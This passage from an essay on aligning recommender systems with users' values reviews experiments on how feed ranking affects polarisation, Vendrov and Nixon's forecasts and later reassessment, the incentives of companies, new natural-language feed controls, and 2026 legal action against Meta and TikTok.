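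### What happens when users choose

Milli and colleagues also tested a simple form of recommender alignment. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they built a new feed of the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement ranking, and it was less partisan.

The new feed was less partisan mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about as much towards the opponents as before. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement ranking.

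This looks a lot like Shah's fourth story. People weren't trying to polarise themselves, but the political material they wanted mostly agreed with their side. The result is awkward for Vendrov, who expected training on considered judgments to be one of the changes that would be good in nearly any world. But it isn't a decisive test of his idea, because a quick answer about whether one wants more tweets like this falls well short of a deliberate judgment made with more time and information. There were also only about twenty tweets to choose from, half picked by the engagement ranking, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce.

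When tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues favoured those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers chose the tie-breaking rule, and users had not asked for it.

### A feed with less hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feeds while they were using them. In July and August 2024, during the US election campaign, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as animosity towards the other party,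 support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

After three days with an unchanged feed, participants spent seven days in one of two randomised experiments. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the second, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. The control groups kept X's ordinary ranking. Across both experiments, 1,256 people finished. The table shows differences from the control group, with feelings towards the other party, anger and sadness all measured on scales from 0 to 100.

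| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two-degree gain in warmth, which Piccardi and colleagues equate with undoing about three years of rising hostility in the United States, is less certain than that comparison suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment, too soon to show whether the change lasted, and the effects on emotions had already disappeared by then. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions,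 as expected if hostile posts are responsible. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

This is good evidence that changing a ranking can do some good, but weaker evidence that X's ranking caused the hostility, since some of those posts would have appeared because people followed the accounts that wrote them. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, so a ranking based on engagement would tend to promote them, but hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones.

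Of the evidence here, the results on anger also come closest to testing the assumed 1% loss of wellbeing, because they compare how people feel on a current recommender and on an altered one. They can't represent an average hour, even though five points out of 100 looks like plenty, because the extension placed its questions where a hostile post was, or would have been, and so captured some of the worst moments in the feed. Participants' feeds were also unusually political. The researchers screened out people who saw little politics, and about a third of the remaining posts were political. The experiment also found no effect on how calm or excited people felt. A 1% gain seems possible for people like these, but the experiment is no reason to expect the same gain for somebody watching cooking videos or choosing a film on Netflix.

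Piccardi and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in time spent on X, visits, reposts or likes. Engagement tended to be slightly lower when hostile posts were removed, and a larger study might find a statistically significant drop.

Together with the work of Milli and colleagues, this partly vindicates both sides. Shah doubted that there was a major problem, and there now seems to be at least a modest one with political content. But he also said that good changes would come from trying to solve a specific problem, and the clearest success came when Piccardi and colleagues picked one harm, defined it in detail and measured it. Giving users more of what they said they wanted had mixed results. The study by Piccardi and colleagues is in some tension with the definition of recommender alignment as fitting users' values, because nobody asked the participants whether they wanted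 to feel warmer towards the other party. The researchers chose that goal because they thought it good for democracy.

### What Vendrov thought in 2025

In September 2025 Vendrov discussed the post with Rai Sur on *The Sentinel Podcast*. He said he wrote it when fear of addiction, echo chambers and extremism was widespread, but "we still don't know if that's true" of the political effects. He said he had seen no compelling quantitative evidence that recommenders had made politics more polarised, and mentioned some evidence that YouTube shows people more opposing views than they would otherwise see. He largely blamed the lack of evidence on technology companies, which hold the data and have legal reasons not to examine it too closely.

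He was right about the largest question, because an experiment that lasts ten days, or even three months, can't reveal what fifteen years of ranked feeds have done to a country's politics, especially if the ranking has changed what politicians and journalists produce. But he was too pessimistic about smaller questions, since Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues both collected data through browser extensions, without the company's help, and learned something about how ranking affects individual readers. The method has limits. For instance, Piccardi and colleagues couldn't access X's full stock of posts, so they had to take the extra hostile ones from other participants' feeds.

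Vendrov was just as unsure about addiction, the first harm on his original list. Short videos seemed to him significantly more addictive than what came before, and he described coming out of three-hour sessions he hadn't enjoyed, but he called this anecdotal. He said that about a third of people report in surveys that they are addicted to their phones, but that they might only mean they would like to use them less. He also wondered what they would be doing instead, since many people spent their evenings watching television long before recommenders existed.

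## Why companies had not already done it, and what happened next

If recommenders waste so much of people's time, a company that fixed its own ought to win users from the rest. Vendrov and Nixon started from the efficient market hypothesis, which implies that companies soon take any large, easy profits. So at least one of three things had to be true: aligned recommenders were not worth much money, they were extremely hard and expensive to build, or the research was a public good, which everyone can use but no single company gains enough from to pay for. Vendrov and Nixon thought the explanation was a mix of the last two.

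Vendrov and Nixon compared aligned recommenders to AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular for classifying images. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested immense resources once it worked. Vendrov and Nixon expected technology companies and venture capitalists to put money and talent into aligned recommenders in the same way, once someone had shown that they were practical and profitable. They thought altruists could help make that happen sooner.

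In the best case Vendrov and Nixon could imagine, a single paper or prototype that took one to three person-years would bring the threshold five years closer. In the worst case, companies already had enough people on the problem and any extra work would be wasted. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 researchers, working for three to five years, would bring the threshold three years closer.

That median implies a much better bargain than the scores in their own table. Three years of the direct benefit comes to 3 million QALYs, and the research would take between 30 and 150 person-years, so each person-year would produce

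3,000,000 ÷ 150 = 20,000 QALYs, up to 3,000,000 ÷ 30 = 100,000 QALYs

Under 80,000 Hours' rubric, this totals about 25 to 26, compared with 20 to 23 in the table. The direct benefit alone would then score close to AI risk. But the extra points depend on companies finishing the work at their own expense. If they ignored the research, the same people would have written some papers and the feeds would not change.

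### What were companies short of?

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender, commented that he didn't know what it would mean for the system to be aligned. He thought it already was in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer its recommendations to random ones. Beyond that, he knew of no way to measure alignment, so he couldn't tell whether anyone was making progress.

One commenter, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations to avoid spending too much time on the site, doubted that every recommender cleared even this low bar. Another suggested that Netflix could survey people on whether it improved their lives and compare the answers with how often they let autoplay choose for them. Sanders liked the idea but saw several difficulties. He said that people claim to want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime, and that few of them rate anything.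 If Netflix followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether their true preference was not to have Netflix. He added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so in theory it departs from what people want only if their own spending does.

This is a fair point about incentives, but a subscription is a crude signal. It shows that a customer thinks the whole service is worth the price. If someone would keep paying whether their evenings were 1% better or 1% worse, Netflix can't detect the difference from their subscription, and 1% is the size of the loss in the 2019 estimate. Another commenter remembered that ten years earlier Netflix had concentrated on films the user would rate highly. The commenter had found this very useful, but Netflix later moved to other measures, and hardly anyone seemed to have valued the old system.

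Others blamed the companies' incentives more directly. One commenter argued that existing methods were already good enough for Facebook to train a classifier and let users turn off inflammatory political news. If Facebook hadn't done so, perhaps it was because advertising rewards a company for keeping people on the site, or because users had nowhere else to go. In that case, the commenter argued, altruists should start new companies instead of doing more research. Another suspected principal-agent problems, in which decision-makers have different interests from the people they act for. A third blamed institutional momentum around daily users and time spent. A fourth called it a political and coordination problem, since the algorithms were doing what their creators intended.

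Vendrov replied that 99% of Facebook's users never touch such switches. A switch that nobody uses doesn't move any of the company's metrics, so no engineer or product manager has a reason to add it. He thought users ignored the switches partly out of laziness but mostly out of distrust. People don't know what a switch labelled something like "inflammatory political news" will remove, and they worry about missing a major national story, a friend's post or their favourite comedian.

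He still thought research was the main bottleneck. Twitter had asked outside researchers to help measure the "health" of its conversations, and Facebook had demoted news. He believed most companies would optimise for a robust, well-validated metric of how well a product fits its users' values if someone gave them one, even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth or revenue. On monopoly, he thought recommender companies were competing fiercely for people's time, and that a monopolist might behave better.

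There is some tension in this reply, because Vendrov attributes the missing switch to incentives: staff don't build things that don't improve the company's metrics. A new metric would help only if executives agreed to judge staff by it, even when it conflicted with the old ones. Facebook's demotion of news is some evidence that executives occasionally will, but a company can demote one kind of content and still make engagement its goal.

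### What would altruists add?

Shah asked why altruists should expect to do better than the people already at these companies. He could see an advantage only if a company's incentives differed from what was good in a way that had real consequences. Another commenter made a similar point about replaceability, or who would have had the job anyway. This commenter thought the issue had attracted so much attention that anyone working on recommenders had probably heard of the risks, but would reconsider if a survey found that many of these staff were ignorant of the risks or too optimistic about them.

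Altruists who did join might not stay effective for long. A commenter who loved the post thought that if the cause failed, the most likely reason would be that people joined large companies to improve the algorithms and were swayed by the existing incentives. Some would come to believe that the current metrics already served users well enough.

Vendrov and Nixon's best answer is that research is a public good. A company might be willing to use a better method but not to pay for inventing it, so altruists can contribute even if the company's incentives are otherwise sound. This argument supports publishing research from a university or non-profit much more strongly than it supports taking an ordinary engineering job at YouTube.

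### The research arrived, mostly from elsewhere

Two years later Vendrov and Nixon helped write the kind of public research they had called for, a paper by Stray and colleagues that collected cases in which companies had changed a recommender to serve some value besides engagement. Spotify counts a playlist as fair if its artists have different levels of popularity. Researchers at Telefónica, a telecoms company, matched a health app's suggestions to users' personalities, for example by suggesting social activities to extroverts, and reported a meaningful gain in wellbeing. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it treated as a stand-in for wellbeing, but nobody had published any results by the time of the paper.

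Most of these companies had followed the same three steps. They noticed a problem, such as clickbait, trained a model to recognise it from examples that people had labelled, and used the model to adjust the ranking. Stray and colleagues thought this worked but was too slow and too reactive, since each problem could take months or years to fix, and designers tended to notice the ones that affected themselves and their friends.

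They proposed four directions for research:

- Develop better measures, borrowing from the wellbeing statistics that governments use.
- Involve the people affected. In one food-donation service, drivers, donors, recipients and staff each built a model of their own preferences, and the models voted on how to allocate deliveries. Participants saw the result as fairer, and it also distributed the food better.
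- Let the system learn people's values through continuing interaction, so that users have more direct control.
- Rely more on informed judgments that people make after reflection.

The first of these is a partial answer to Sanders. Stray and colleagues accepted that no single definition of value would suit every recommender, but argued that useful measures of widely shared values already exist.

A year later Stray led a much larger group of 21 authors, including staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, in writing *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022). They still listed better measures, long-term outcomes and "recommender controls that people use" among the open problems. They also noted that subscription services need to keep their customers, but that existing recommenders struggle to optimise for such a long-term outcome. This is another reason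 to doubt that subscriptions had solved the problem.

Effective altruists had a smaller part in this. A few dozen later posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and its sister site LessWrong link to the 2019 post, and most were written by 2022. They include a long list of candidate causes and an appeal for collaborators posted after Tristan Harris's podcast interview. People found the idea interesting, but there is little sign that the movement developed it into a field of work.

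This makes the forecast easier to test. By 2022 more than twenty people from industry, universities and non-profits were publishing together on the subject, and others later ran the ranking experiments described earlier. Not all of them worked on it full time, so the effort may have been smaller than Vendrov and Nixon had in mind. Still, a research community of roughly the right size existed, and companies did not rush to apply its work.

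### The marginal user

Vendrov offered an explanation in *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, a 2023 essay about why popular software gets worse. One of his examples was OkCupid, a dating site that once had detailed profiles and compatibility scores but came to resemble Tinder, where people swipe through photographs. He blamed the way companies count daily active users. People who love a product open it every day whatever the company does, so the company can raise the count only by keeping someone who was about to leave or attracting someone who is barely interested. Companies therefore end up designing for these marginal users, who have little patience and no interest in settings.

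Suppose a video app tests a screen that asks 100 people about their goals. The screen gives 98 of them much better evenings, and they come back the next day, as they would have anyway. The other two find it annoying and leave. The company sees daily users fall by 2% and scraps the screen, without having measured how much the other 98 benefited.

By this argument, a company can keep making changes that most of its users would reject, even if no one there wishes them harm. Better technology alone probably won't fix this, because even an excellent tool for reflection will fail the same test if it takes a little effort at the start.

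Vendrov gave a milder account in his 2025 podcast interview with Sur. He said that teams at Google looked at about twenty measures and interviewed users, and a committee then decided whether to launch a change. The committee sometimes accepted a drop in viewing time in return for a benefit such as less toxic content. He had heard that Meta focused more single-mindedly on engagement. So companies are under strong pressure to cater to the marginal user, but managers can resist it when they measure the benefit of doing so.

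### Vendrov's reassessment

Sur read out the 2019 prediction that early successes would attract more and more funding and research, and asked whether Vendrov still agreed. Vendrov said he was annoyed that it hadn't happened. He had tried to work on conversational recommenders at Google Research, where people used to object that no company could look into a user's soul to find out what they really wanted. He thought language models had removed that obstacle, because a model could ask someone about the happiest moment of their past month and how to have more like it. Yet as far as he knew, nobody had built a recommender that did this, and the endless feed seemed more dominant than ever.

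He concluded that he had believed too strongly in efficient markets. He now thought that technology follows fairly random trends and that most people copy everyone else, so if he didn't build an aligned recommender, perhaps nobody would.

This both strengthens and weakens the case for the cause. If companies were not going to align their recommenders anyway, a success could be worth 1 million QALYs a year, on the 2019 figures, for much longer than the few years altruists could otherwise have saved. But a paper is much less likely to produce that success, because nobody is waiting to use it. The work shifts from research towards starting companies and changing incentives, as several commenters had recommended in 2019.

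Vendrov had come to agree with them in part. He argued that YouTube might gain in the long run from making its users more successful, but if it shows someone a maths video while TikTok offers a cute cat, the person switches to TikTok. His own design was an app that opens by asking users how they are, talks with them about what has gone wrong or what they want, and then suggests a book, a video or another person with similar thoughts. He hoped people would pay $10 or $20 a month for it. More speculatively, he suggested that a user could sign over 1% of their lifetime income to a recommender, which would then profit from helping them do well.

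He remained puzzled because he couldn't believe that fooling people was more profitable than giving them what they want. The marginal-user argument explains much of this puzzle. A company can miss a large profit if its experiments are too short and its metrics too narrow to detect it.

### Feeds that take instructions

Within three months of the podcast, two of the largest platforms announced feeds that users could steer in ordinary language. YouTube announced its version in November 2025, according to Social Media Today. A user types a prompt, such as a request for short guided meditations to unwind after work, and gets a matching feed. YouTube still describes the feature as experimental and offers it only in English in the United States. Each user can have one feed of this kind at a time, next to the normal homepage, and the prompt expires after 30 days without use.

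Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a feature that goes further, because it changes the main product. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram infers they like, and can type in what they want more or less of. Instagram launched this for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 and extended it to the whole app in June 2026. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The request lasts three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026).

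Bluesky, a smaller social network, has built a separate app called Attie, where people describe the posts they want and an AI agent builds the feed. Bluesky's Jay Graber presented it as an alternative to platforms that use AI to increase the time people spend on them. Attie was invitation-only when The Next Web (2026) reported on it in March, and the sample prompts on its website included requests for things like electronic music from people in the user's network.

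Vendrov's complaint therefore needs some qualification, because large companies have now built part of what he and Nixon proposed. Instagram's summary loosely resembles their proposed monthly report on how people spend their time. But these controls mostly let people choose topics. YouTube's meditation prompt comes closest to a personal goal, but YouTube promises only to find suitable videos, not to learn whether the user unwinds. None of these companies describes a system that asks people what they value, follows a goal over months and checks whether the feed has helped. YouTube does say it is monitoring how its feature affects views, watch time and revenue.

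It is also unclear how many people will use the new controls. Typing a sentence takes less effort than searching through menus, and a sentence can be more precise than a switch, which helps with both problems Vendrov identified in 2019. But he later worked on digital wellbeing tools, such as time limits, and guessed that fewer than 10% of people used them, perhaps nearer 1%. Stray, Halevy and colleagues add that fake controls can make users more satisfied, while users may fail to notice real ones that have large effects. Popularity would therefore be poor evidence that the new controls work.

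### Pressure from the law

Vendrov told Sur that serious regulation in the United States would probably begin with children, because legislators who accept little other regulation will act to protect them. Less than a year later, in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the proposed terms include a hard cap on children's daily time, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. The payment is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Although the cap doesn't change Meta's incentives for adults, it may matter more than the payment in the long run, because Meta earns nothing extra from a more compulsive feed once a child has reached the limit.

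On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms. The Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or weight loss is shown more and more of them. The law requires very large platforms to assess such risks diligently and take effective measures against them, so the case has implications for other companies with similar feeds (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Officials told reporters that this was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

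The changes the Commission wants are close to the 2019 proposal. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that TikTok would have to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. A fine that large could outweigh a small loss of daily users, so it might push TikTok to change its recommendations, as Vendrov had hoped a good metric would.

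It would not settle what TikTok should optimise for instead. Stray, Halevy and colleagues asked whether a recommender that can detect a user's eating disorder should withhold the dieting videos that user asks for. The Commission wants TikTok both to respect explicit preferences and to protect people from harmful sequences of videos, and these demands conflict for that user.
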